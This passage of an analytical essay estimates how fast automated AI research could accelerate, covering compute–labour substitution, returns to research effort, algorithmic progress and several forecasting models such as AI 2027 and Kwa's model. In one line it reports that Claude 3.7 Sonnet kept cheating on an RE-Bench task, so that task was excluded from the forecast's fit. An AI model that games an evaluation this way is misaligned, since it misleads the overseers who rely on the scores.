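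In the combined results, 1 percent more compute was associated with a 0.15 to 0.18 percent larger improvement, and a 1 percent stronger team with a 0.28 to 0.30 percent larger one. Doubling compute would increase the improvement by 11 to 13 percent, and doubling the team's strength would increase it by 21 to 23 percent. Across all versions of the estimates, the elasticities imply that a cost-minimising laboratory would spend 29 to 44 percent of its budget on compute. That is well above the share spent on equipment in American science, which is generally below 20 percent.

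These results assume that σ is 1, so Besiroglu and colleagues tested the assumption. If labour and compute were strong complements, teams with a lot of one and little of the other would do worse than the Cobb-Douglas function predicts. They found almost no such penalty. Their estimates of σ cluster tightly around 1, and are slightly above it for the tasks with the most data.

This data is better than the company panel, but it measures something somewhat different, because it counts only the compute each team used to train its published model and excludes failed experiments. More training compute also makes a model more accurate without any new ideas, so part of the measured effect comes from scale rather than research. The test relies on an approximation that is accurate only when σ is near 1, so it is weaker evidence against values near 0 or 2.

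### Davidson's case for a weaker bottleneck

In an essay for Forethought, Davidson argues that σ in AI research is probably between 0.83 and 1, higher than the manufacturing figure of 0.7. Most economists' estimates cover only the first year or so after inputs change, and estimates over longer periods are higher. Charles Jones has suggested that this is because people, given time, invent ways of working that suit the new mix of inputs. Davidson thinks AI researchers could do this in days or weeks. However, finding the best use for abundant labour may require experiments, which faster thinking does not shorten.

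Factory data also measure the effect of adding workers rather than the effect of making them better. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. That would exceed the ceiling of 5 that a σ of 0.7 implies for unlimited labour. The survey is very small, but it points to a real gap in the manufacturing evidence, which comes from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold.

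Davidson bases his range for σ mainly on the argument that low values imply implausibly low ceilings on the speed of progress. He finds it hard to believe that unlimited, maximally intelligent labour would speed up progress less than tenfold, so he rules out values below about 0.77. He argues that such researchers could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early, and optimise every part of the software, whereas a washing-machine factory would gain far less from similar efforts. This is still a judgement about the point in dispute, and Davidson acknowledges that a sceptic could accept the low ceiling.

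He also points out that a compute shortage would stop progress only if it blocked every good route to better AI. If training new designs takes too many chips, AI companies could instead improve the tools around a model or have the model generate its own training data.

With equal weights on labour and compute, the proposed values of σ have these consequences for a hundredfold increase in labour:

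| σ | Origin | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Whitfill and Wu, near-frontier experiments | none |
| 0.7 | US manufacturing | 3.7-fold |
| 0.83 | Forethought, lower end | 6-fold |
| 0.89 | Whitfill and Wu, adjusted prices | 7-fold |
| 1 | Besiroglu and colleagues | 10-fold |
| 2.58 | Whitfill and Wu, raw compute | 35-fold |

The two ends of Davidson's range do not diverge much until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware, despite compute bottlenecks.

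Forecasters have chosen values across most of this range. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses a Cobb-Douglas function. Tadepalli uses a baseline σ of 0.61 and allows values from 0 to 0.83, though his σ applies to research tasks and to the compute that runs AI workers. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) leaves out labour, so algorithmic progress depends only on experimental compute.

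### Running the function backwards

A critic of the CES argument imagined a company with today's AI researchers but only an abacus for compute. Because the CES function treats labour and compute alike, someone at that company could argue that even modern GPUs would speed up its research only about fivefold. The critic considered this absurd and concluded that the same argument about labour must also be wrong.

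The objection fails in that form because the ceiling of 5 assumes that labour and compute matter equally at the starting point. At the abacus company, compute would be the only constraint, so research effort would rise almost in proportion to it, and the CES function would correctly predict an enormous gain from GPUs. Davidson made much the same reply.

A historical version of the argument is harder to dismiss. The critic estimated that over 13 years, compute for AI experiments had grown about 100-million-fold and research labour by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. If labour grew a thousandfold, the elasticity of substitution σ is 0.7, and the two inputs have equal weight today, then compute would have accounted for 99 percent of the value of all inputs at the start of the period. Doubling the number of researchers then would have raised research effort by only 0.4 percent. Companies would have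 spent nearly everything on chips at first, and a falling share as chips got cheaper. In Whitfill and Wu's data, labour's share of spending has fallen instead.

Davidson found this argument convincing against the version with raw compute, and it moved him further towards values of σ above 0.83. It does not work against the version with near-frontier experiments, because their number has barely grown. With a thousandfold increase in labour and a constant number of experiments, the same function gives compute a share of about 5 percent at the start and 50 percent today. If labour grew only tenfold after allowing for quality and duplicated work, as Davidson guesses, the starting share is 27 percent, so compute's share still rises, as it did in reality.

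The evidence on budgets counts against strong complementarity only if small experiments remain useful as models grow. In the Forethought essay, Davidson gives two reasons to think they do. First, researchers may be able to extrapolate from experiments that use ever smaller fractions of a company's compute. Second, algorithmic progress has not slowed, even though the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago. The number has fallen because training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI compute. A sceptic could answer that researchers were the scarcer input for most of that decade, so having fewer experiments did little harm until recently. The rising share of compute in company budgets fits that answer.

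Extrapolation is the more promising reply because labour might improve it. Whitfill and Wu hold x constant, but if AI researchers learned to get the same information from experiments a tenth of the size, the same chips could run ten times as many useful experiments. Labour would then substitute for compute even if σ, as defined in the frontier version, were zero.

### When better algorithms stretch the same chips

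A CES function describes how labour and compute combine at one moment. It does not describe how better algorithms make a fixed stock of chips more productive over time. A model proposed in 2026 for the case of constant physical compute puts that effect into the Jones equation directly. With a single λ for both inputs, it can be written as

dA/dt = δ · A^(1−β) · [(A^m · E)^(1−a) · (A^n · L)^a]^λ

When A rises by 1 percent, m is the percentage by which the effective compute for experiments rises, and n the percentage by which AI researchers become more effective. With E and L fixed, progress accelerates if

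λ · [(1−a) · m + a · n] > β

Davidson and Houlden's forecast corresponds to m = 0 and n = 1, where better algorithms give a company more AI labour but no more experiments. Suppose a is 0.5, λ is 0.75 and β is 0.5. The left-hand side is then 0.375, which is less than β, so progress slows. If better algorithms increase experiments by the same proportion as labour, so that m is also 1, the left-hand side is 0.75, which is greater than β, and progress accelerates.

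This equation still assumes that σ is 1 at any given moment, but a CES function can replace the term in square brackets. If σ is below 1, the input that grows more slowly eventually holds back the other, and the condition becomes λ > β/min(m, n). When m and n are both 1, doubling A doubles both effective inputs, so research effort doubles whatever σ is. The condition is then λ > β, or r > 1, as if the inputs were substitutes. Davidson put this argument to the two economists, who accepted it and said it had changed their view.

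Better algorithms may not increase effective research labour and effective experimental compute equally. Experiments consist largely of training, while AI workers use compute for inference, and a company could make one more efficient without the other. The size of n is also unknown. The write-up of the 2026 model describes this as probably the most important gap, because no other field has had researchers who improve along with their own results.

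If useful experiments have to grow with the largest training runs, m is zero, and a σ below 1 once again stops the acceleration. A company could avoid this for a time by using less and less compute to train AI researchers of the same capability, rather than training more capable ones.

How large experiments need to be therefore affects both the estimate of σ and how much σ matters. Cunningham and colleagues write that it is still unclear whether larger training runs increase the need for experimental compute. An experiment could settle the value of σ by randomly assigning comparable research teams widely different amounts of labour and experimental compute, then checking whether the algorithms they found still worked in training runs as large as the leading ones.

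## How fast do returns to research effort diminish?

Even with ample compute for experiments, AI research would accelerate only if extra research effort produced enough extra algorithmic efficiency. The returns to research, r, measure this relationship. With full automation and ample compute, progress accelerates when r is above 1. Estimates of r for AI range from below 1 to above it, largely because analysts disagree about what to count as effort and efficiency.

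### Dividing one growth rate by another

When progress is steady, r equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The growth rates in this section are natural logarithms of yearly multiples, so something that triples every year has a growth rate of ln 3, or 1.10.

Image recognition is a convenient example. Erdil and colleagues use an estimate that training efficiency in this field doubled every nine months between 2012 and 2022, which is a growth rate of ln 2 / 0.75, or 0.924. They measure effort by the number of people who published on the subject. Their result implies that this number grew about 1.9-fold a year, or 0.637, so

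r = 0.924 / 0.637 ≈ 1.45

Each doubling of effort therefore went with a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency (2^1.45).

This shortcut can go badly wrong when progress is not steady. Cunningham and colleagues show how quickly the growth rate of A itself changes. With g for growth rates, the Jones equation gives

proportional change in g_A per year = λ · g_R − β · g_A

On a steady path, g_A is constant, so r = λ/β equals g_A/g_R. The open-source chess program Stockfish was apparently far from such a path. Between 2013 and 2024, its efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and the number of tests its developers ran grew by 23 percent a year, which suggests an r of 2.4. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the equation to the program's whole history, they got an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. With their values of 0.39 for λ and 0.48 for β, λg_R − βg_A is −0.17, so Stockfish's growth rate should have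 been falling by about 17 percent a year. Dividing the two growth rates overestimated r almost threefold because it treated a temporary pace as permanent.

The chess study measures effort by counting tests, which is closer to experimental compute than to labour. The studies of other kinds of software count people, so their values of r are not strictly comparable with the chess study's value.

### Chips, the economy and software

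The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They measured research productivity, which is the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. Doubling the density of computer chips every two years came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

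Despite that steep fall in research productivity, r for chips was high. Chip density doubled every two years, a growth rate of 0.35 a year, while the number of researchers rose 18-fold over about four decades, a growth rate of only 0.07, so the ratio is about 5. For the American economy as a whole, the economists estimated r at about 0.32. They used a different method, but dividing the growth rate of productivity (1.41 percent a year) by that of research effort (5.15 percent) gives a similar figure, 0.27. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, yet an extra 1 percent of effort raised chip density by about 5 percent and economy-wide productivity by only 0.3 percent.

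Erdil and colleagues reanalysed the American data and found only weak evidence that research effort mattered at all. Productivity and research effort rose together so closely (a correlation of 0.974) that 66 yearly observations provide only about as much information as three for distinguishing λ from β. The data could not rule out a λ of zero. Anyone who already believes that researchers drive productivity can still use the estimate of r, which is more precise than the estimate of either exponent. Erdil and colleagues also cite critics who argue that the results, especially for chips, change a lot under other reasonable measures of effort.

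For four kinds of software, they had only an average rate of improvement and a count of authors:

| Field | Efficiency doubled every | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

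SAT solvers are programs that work out whether a logical formula can be true, and linear programming finds the best plan under a set of constraints. Linear programming improved very slowly, but its r is about 1 because the number of authors also grew slowly.

Only the interval for SAT solvers excludes 1, and that estimate has the weakest basis. Erdil and colleagues derived its doubling time by combining the usual two-year doubling for chips with a statement in a paper's abstract that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. All four estimates also depend on a starting assumption that r could be anywhere from 0.03 to 37.5. A single growth rate narrowed that range a great deal, but it cannot show whether the Jones equation describes the field.

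Analysts also tend to study fields that have made measurable progress. Eth and Davidson cite a survey of many kinds of algorithms. Nearly half of the classes surveyed had seen essentially no efficiency gains on large problems over several decades, while about a quarter had doubled in efficiency in less than a year on average. If people kept working on the first group, its r was close to zero. Language models have been among the successes so far, but that does not guarantee that their r will stay the same.

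### Why Ho and Whitfill's estimates fall on both sides of 1

Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of the returns to research effort, 1.2 to 1.9, come from counting published papers on computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Chan and colleagues use these estimates in their forecast. Giving compute two thirds of the weight in research brings the effective returns below 1.

These results are compatible because they concern different questions. For example, Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI, written as growth rates, are about 1.10 for algorithmic efficiency, 0.85 for staff and 1.30 for compute.

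| Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What is r if staff are the only input? | 1.10 / 0.85 | 1.29 |
| What is r if staff and compute both count? | 1.10 / (⅓ × 0.85 + ⅔ × 1.30) | 0.96 |
| What is the return to labour if compute stays fixed? | ⅓ × 0.96 | 0.32 |

The first calculation includes only staff as an input, so it attributes to them the progress that came from extra chips. The second includes both staff and compute. Because compute grew faster than staff, total effort also grew faster than staff, and r is lower. The third calculation describes a company that has automated its research but cannot get more chips. Under a Cobb-Douglas function with these weights, 1 percent more labour raises research effort by only a third of a percent, so the return to labour is a third of r. Dividing the estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 by three in the same way gives 0.4 to 0.6.

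Ho and Whitfill think compute's true weight could be from 59 to 75 percent, depending on which staff and costs one counts. That range hardly affects r, which stays between 0.93 and 0.99. It has more effect on the return to labour, which ranges from 0.23 to 0.40.

### How fast algorithms improve

The growth rate of 1.10 for algorithmic efficiency means that efficiency triples every year. That figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, and covers only pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. In a later review for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho gives a best guess of tenfold a year for all of training, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to 50-fold.

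The interval is wide because analysts must infer progress from a small number of released models, and companies often keep the training compute secret. One method is to pick a level of capability and track how much training compute models have needed to reach it over time. With so few models, this can produce absurd results. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would raise efficiency about 240-million-fold in a year (5^12).

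The alternative is to fit a statistical model to data from many AI models, but the estimate then depends on the choice of statistical model. The paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index estimates progress at sixfold, tenfold or 20-fold a year, depending on the method. Ho's 2024 paper assumed that every company had equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the estimate in either direction, and that true progress might be as much as nine times slower.

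Replacing threefold with tenfold roughly doubles estimates of r, because r depends on the logarithm of the yearly multiple, and ln 10 is 2.1 times ln 3. For OpenAI, r would rise from 0.96 to 2.0. This is a smaller increase than the several-fold one that Epoch AI's review suggests. Even a doubling may be too much if progress has sped up recently, because the tenfold figure would then describe a faster period than the data on staff and compute, and research effort may also have grown faster in that period.

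### Gains that depend on scale

All these estimates treat a better algorithm as a fixed multiplier on compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small language models with and without important innovations. Most innovations made training less than twice as efficient. Combined with the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers, the innovations made it 7.9 times as efficient, although multiplying the separate gains predicts 21.7 times. Adding published estimates for innovations they did not test brought the total to 76 times. The 2024 paper had estimated the gain between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold.

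Gundlach and colleagues explain much of the gap by showing that the advantage of transformers grows with the size of the training run. In their experiments, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. They extrapolate that the transformer's advantage was 352-fold at the scale of a typical notable model in 2023. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data, which also helps more at large scale, added a factor of 3.7. Improvements that work equally well at any scale added a factor of 2.6. Multiplying the three factors gives a gain of about 3,360-fold over 11 years, or 2.1-fold a year. At small scale, the gain over the same period was 76-fold, or about 1.5-fold a year.

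If this is right, part of the measured growth in A came from larger training runs rather than new research. The measured rate also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers that all use the same efficient design, mixture of experts. The series becomes 63 percent more efficient every year relative to LSTMs, but shows no progress relative to ordinary transformers because it is always twice as efficient as they are.

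If research effort grows as fast as it did at OpenAI, an annual gain of 2.1-fold gives an r of 0.64, and a gain of 1.5-fold gives 0.35. Counting only the improvements that work equally well at any scale would give about 0.08. That would be too low, because the transformer took research to invent and was a large improvement even at small scale.

The 2023 estimate extrapolates far beyond the experiments, whose largest models had 29 million parameters, to runs roughly 100,000 times the size of the largest LSTM runs. Developers have also spent far more time learning how to train large transformers than large LSTMs, which could exaggerate the gap. Using data on published models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* had looked for gains that grow with scale and found them negligible. However, newer models have usually also been larger, so such data cannot easily separate the effects of scale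 and time. The experiments are better evidence on this point because they vary the two independently.

Scale also cannot explain all gains in capabilities. Ho points out that capabilities improved in the year before his review without much growth in training compute. He now thinks an intelligence explosion is less likely than he used to, but he still sees about a 15 percent chance of software improving roughly 100,000-fold in a year.

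### How much of the progress is better data

Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for the progress that growth in compute does not explain. In his view, most of that progress comes from better training data. Companies now filter their data heavily, generate some of it with other models and spend billions of dollars on the rest.

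Some of these gains also reflect uncounted compute. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI's review gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the abilities of the model it learned from while using 3 percent as much training compute. Analysts usually count only the small model's compute, so the larger model's contribution appears as a gain in efficiency.

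Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested Millidge's claim at small scale. They took one public training recipe and one public dataset for each period from 2019 to 2025, trained models on different combinations, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. These gains overlapped, since the newest data and recipe together made training about 15 times as efficient over six years (1.57 times a year), far less than the 44 times expected if the two gains had multiplied.

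The balance may be different in leading models. Small models can absorb little, so they benefit most from carefully chosen data. Patel and Han suggest that large models may do better with more data of lower average quality. The experiment also does not measure the main benefit of many newer recipes, which was to make very large training runs possible.

The effect on r depends on where the better data came from. By Patel and Han's figures, data accounts for about two thirds of the gains, measured in logarithms. If companies had bought this improvement from outside suppliers, research effort would account for only the remaining third, and OpenAI's r would fall from 0.96 to about 0.33. But most of the gains in the experiment came from better ways of filtering the same web pages, which is research. Ryan Greenblatt notes that automated researchers could easily test such methods by training models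 on different selections of data and comparing the results. The lower figure is more appropriate for gains from data that human experts have to write and from collecting more of the web, which is finite.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that data shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it from accelerating. Patel and Han did not test whether synthetic data can replace new human data, and the answer could greatly affect r.

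### A range for r

The next table starts from the OpenAI figures and changes one assumption at a time. The last column applies the one-third weight on labour for a company whose experimental compute is fixed.

| Assumption | Yearly growth in A | Yearly growth in effort | r | Return to labour with fixed compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3-fold | 3.2-fold | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| Faster progress, counting all of training | 10-fold | 3.2-fold | 2.0 | 0.67 |
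| Gains measured at large scale | 2.1-fold | 3.2-fold | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Gains measured at small scale | 1.5-fold | 3.2-fold | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Gains from data come from outside research | 1.5-fold | 3.2-fold | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Effort grew more slowly than company figures suggest | 3-fold | 2-fold | 1.6 | 0.53 |

The twofold growth in the last row is an invented figure for effort that includes academic research. The two rows on scale combine progress from 2012 to 2023 with effort from more recent years. If effort grew more slowly in the earlier period, the values of r in those two rows are too low.

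A reasonable range for r is therefore about 0.3 to 2, with values near 1 the most plausible. The evidence is too weak to tell whether r is more likely to be above or below 1. Combining the assumptions could push r outside this range. r should fall as algorithms approach their limits.

For a company with a fixed stock of chips and a one-third weight on labour, the corresponding range of returns is about 0.1 to 0.7. The return would exceed 1 only if r were above 3, which would require algorithmic efficiency to have grown more than 30-fold a year. That rate is inside Epoch AI's interval but three times its best guess. If better algorithms increase effective experimental compute as much as effective AI labour, the one-third weight no longer reduces the return, and the range of 0.3 to 2 applies. A more precise estimate of r would therefore do little to show whether the return exceeds 1 unless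 researchers also found out how much experimental compute automated research needs.

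## Forecasting models that convert benchmark trends into research speed

Forecasting when AI research will be automated requires choosing a value for every link between benchmark scores and progress, including links that nobody has measured. Several forecasters have done this since 2025. Their models start from similar trends and differ mainly in where the forecasters rely on judgement.

### AI 2027

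In AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI companies automate their own research during 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI agent that would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company could run 30 of these agents for every research engineer it employs, using 5 percent of its compute.

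Their first method extends METR's time-horizon trend. It starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and assumes a doubling every 4.5 months. Eli Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about ten years, and Nikola Jurkovic about six weeks. Both gave 40 percent or more to the possibility that each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last. The table shows what these choices imply, assuming 2,000 working hours a year and no help from AI along the way:

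| Horizon needed | Doublings | Time if doublings stay the same length | Time if each is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 10 | 3.7 years | 2.4 years |
| Ten years | 16 | 6.1 years | 3.1 years |

If doublings keep getting shorter, the horizon becomes infinite in only 45 months. The shape of the trend therefore affects the forecast at least as much as an 80-fold disagreement about the target horizon.

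The second method starts from RE-Bench. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to the best scores on five of its seven tasks, leaving out one that agents could pass by luck and one on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept cheating. The curve reached a score of 1.5, roughly the level of the best humans, in 2026. They then estimated how many months of progress, at the 2024 pace, separate an agent with that score from a superhuman coder. Lifland's medians were 18 months for longer tasks, 7 for lower cost and higher speed, 6 for working without tests or scores, 3 for large codebases and about 9 for everything else. These add up to about three and a half years, and most are based on judgement or on evidence other than RE-Bench.

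Lifland's medians from the two methods were 2027 and 2028. He put his overall forecast at 2030 to allow for factors neither method covers.

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, then give each milestone a "progress multiplier", their name for the research speed-up:

| Milestone | Multiplier | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | guesses about the effects of cheap, fast coding |
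| Superhuman AI researcher (matches the best human, but faster and in many copies) | 25 | small surveys of AI researchers |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (vastly better than the best human) | 250 | a survey on the value of better human researchers |
| Artificial superintelligence (vastly better at every cognitive task) | 2,000 | comparison with the previous step |

They got 5 by multiplying several guesses. Fast coding would let a company concentrate its chips on the most valuable project (1.5 to 3 times), run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), waste fewer of them (1.2 to 2) and design richer ones (1.1 to 1.5). The company would lose up to a fifth of the gain because the agents are copies with the same blind spots. The product was 5.8.

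The same approach gave 417 for the superhuman researcher, which Kokotajlo and Lifland rejected as too high, relying on surveys instead. The median estimate from six AI safety researchers was that they would progress 60 percent as fast with a tenth of the compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40 percent for leading companies, where research needs more compute. Because someone who works 30 times as fast has a thirtieth of the compute per hour of thought, they reduced the gain from 30 to 7. Multiplying this by factors for more workers (3), better workers (2.5) and lost diversity (about 0.5) gave 26. With the original 60 percent, the result would have been about twice as high.

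Another calculation, based on a survey of five people from AI companies, gave 24. These were apparently the same five people whose answers Davidson and Houlden used. The agreement between 24 and 26 is weaker support than it looks because both calculations include the same guess of 2.5 for better workers.

Kokotajlo and Lifland turn these multipliers into dates by estimating how long humans alone would need for each step. For the step from superhuman to superintelligent researcher, they assume that ten years of research lead to an AI as good as a company's median researcher, and five more to one as good as its best. The next step is twice as large, measured in doublings of total research:

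15 × (15/10)² − 15 ≈ 19 years

Their simulation compresses this into about four months, with a multiplier that rises from 25 to 250. Changing the five years to ten would raise the 19 to 60. Their median for the whole path from superhuman coder to superintelligence is about one year, but the 80 percent interval runs from a few months to more than 70 years.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) replaces the separate milestone estimates with one continuous simulation. Its main milestone is the "automated coder", which is reached when a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

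The model extrapolates how the time horizon grows with effective compute, and the forecaster chooses the horizon that an automated coder needs. Together these determine the effective compute required for full coding automation. Before that point, AI takes over a growing share of coding tasks. Coding labour and experimental compute determine how many experiments the company can run, and "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, determines how valuable each one is. The number of experiments multiplied by the value of each gives the research effort that enters the Jones equation.

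Compute limits progress because labour and experimental compute are mild complements in the model, with a median elasticity of substitution of about 0.87. Better taste avoids this limit by making each experiment more valuable. If taste doubles m times for each doubling of algorithmic efficiency, A, and compute is fixed, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(m−β). Taste alone then produces self-sustaining acceleration when m is greater than β.

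With Lifland's median inputs, each doubling of the research speed-up takes 20 percent longer than the last. Doublings get shorter in 38 percent of simulations. The forecasters had no direct measurements of how fast AI's research taste improves, so they looked at how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other skills.

With median inputs, the new model predicts the superhuman coder in December 2031, five years later than the old model did. About two of those years come from assuming that AI speeds up research less before the milestone. The old model had in effect set β to zero. A coding error had also inflated the effect of partial automation, which made the old date about nine months too early. Including experimental compute and expecting slower growth in chips and staff each add roughly another year. The AI Futures Project says these corrections changed its views more than new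 evidence did.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Time horizons had been doubling faster than they had assumed. Kokotajlo also cut the required time horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

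In August the AI Futures Project conceded that nobody knows which horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon is enough. It now gives most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. In the simplest version, uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate:

time remaining = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo uses an uplift of 2 now, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months, which puts the automated coder 21 months away, in about May 2028. Starting from an uplift of 1.5 would add five months. Using the 3.5-month doubling time that the project derived from Anthropic's staff surveys would subtract six. However, the earlier survey figure is a median for heavy users of Claude Code and the later one is an average for a different group, so some of the apparent growth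 may reflect differences in who answered.

The project added a third method based on company revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. This agreement is at most weak evidence that the dates are right, because the same people chose the inputs and all three methods share the model's assumptions about compute. One reader also objected that if AI makes programmers much faster, that does not show it can work without them.

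### Kwa's simpler model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. In February 2026, METR published a version by Thomas Kwa with eight. Kwa objected that one parameter, which sets whether horizon doublings get shorter, could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. His model leaves out time horizons altogether:

dA/dt = [L/(1−f)]^α · C^ζ · A^(1−β)

f = 1 / [1 + (H/(C·A))^v]

Here L is the number of human researchers, C is compute, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the other tasks, so labour uplift is 1/(1−f). H is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly f rises as effective compute grows. The exponents α and ζ are the returns to labour and compute.

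Kwa calls his input ranges educated guesses. He assumes that in January 2026, AI could do 25 to 50 percent of the tasks and A was growing fivefold a year. The median simulation reaches 99 percent automation in 2032.

A short calculation shows where that date comes from. The second equation implies that f/(1−f) equals (C·A/H)^v. If f starts at 37.5 percent, this ratio has to grow 165-fold to reach 99 percent. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year in the model's early years, so effective compute grows 13-fold. If that pace simply continued, the results across Kwa's range for v would be:

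| 1/v | Growth in effective compute needed | Date of 99% automation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2,100-fold | early 2029 |
| 2.85 (midpoint) | 2 million-fold | autumn 2031 |
| 4.2 | 2 billion-fold | spring 2034 |

This calculation leaves out the feedback from automation to research, yet the middle row is only about a year from Kwa's median. The forecast therefore depends much more on continued growth than on acceleration.

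Kwa also expects research output to rise 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035, mostly because of growth in compute. At the midpoints of his ranges, a 100-fold labour uplift multiplies research output by only about 2.6, while a thousandfold increase in compute multiplies it by more than 100.

He made several conservative assumptions, including that AI never automates everything and that research tasks combine in fixed proportions. Using a Cobb-Douglas function for labour and compute, however, makes the predicted date earlier. The model also has no separate term for research taste, so it gives little information about how fast progress would be after automation.

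Labour uplift minus one equals f/(1−f), so in Kwa's model it grows exponentially as long as effective compute does. The AI Futures Project adopted this rule for coding in August. At Kwa's midpoints, uplift minus one doubles about every nine months, compared with every five months in Kokotajlo's calculation. Using nine months in that calculation would change its result from May 2028 to late 2029.

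### What happens if compute growth slows

Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker estimate how much a slowdown in compute would delay longer time horizons. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* leaves out labour, so on a steady path A grows r times as fast as experimental compute. If training and experimental compute grow together,

growth rate of horizon = ε · (1 + r) · growth rate of compute

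where ε is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1 percent. If ε is constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

To check whether ε is constant, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models within each family share the same algorithms. A single value of ε, about 0.45, explained 95 percent of the variation after they adjusted for how efficiently each model had used its training compute. The largest models did slightly worse than this predicts, and two families are a small sample.

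Under OpenAI's own spending projections, compute growth slows from about 2028. This moves the projected date for a 50% horizon of one month from 2029 to 2033, and makes the date for an 80% horizon of one month seven years later. Adding human researchers changes little, since halving compute growth still cuts horizon growth by about 45 percent. Adding AI researchers could change a lot, but the model rules out self-sustaining acceleration by assumption.

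### A survey of forecasters

In a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked for the probability of a threefold acceleration, defined as a two-year period before 2029 in which effective compute grows by as large a factor as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Eight people with experience in AI or AI forecasting gave a median of 20 percent, and ten "superforecasters" with strong records on other topics gave a median of 8 percent.

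If algorithms supplied half of past growth and training compute kept its old pace, algorithmic progress would have to become five times as fast for overall growth to triple (0.5 × 5 + 0.5 = 3). AI 2027 uses the same fivefold multiplier for a superhuman coder, and the speedup would have to last two years.

METR also asked participants how certain test results would change their answers. If AI outperformed human researchers on month-long open-ended projects, the two groups' medians would be 20.5 and 18 percent, closing most of the gap between them. Neither group thought that AI beating humans on RE-Bench would be very informative, since many already expected it by 2027. One participant doubted that the benchmark captures novelty or open-ended planning. The medians are only suggestive because there were so few participants and their answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude.

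### The assumption that matters most

| Forecast | Influential assumption | Effect of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027: superhuman coder | whether horizon doublings get shorter | January 2027 or September 2028 |
| AI Futures Model: automated coder (Kokotajlo, December 2025) | whether horizon doublings get shorter | 2029 or 2034 |
| AI Futures Model: speed after coding is automated | how fast research taste improves | one year or 1.75 years |
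| Kwa: 99% automation | how much effective compute each gain in automation needs | 2029 to 2034 in the calculation above |
| Compute slowdown: one-month horizon | growth of compute after 2028 | 2029 or 2033 |

The forecast date of automation usually depends most on the assumption about how quickly gains in capability become work that AI can take over. Forecasters who rely on time horizons set this speed through the required horizon and the shape of the trend. Kwa sets it through v, which is closely related to u, the unknown factor in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration. Diminishing returns affect the date less than one might expect. Even with β at 0.9, Kwa's median moves only to 2034.

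The speed of progress after automation depends much more on whether better research outpaces the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The AI Futures Project considers the rate at which research taste improves by far the most important input at that stage. Kokotajlo and Lifland disagree about this rate, which explains much of the difference between their forecasts.

### How the forecasts have done so far

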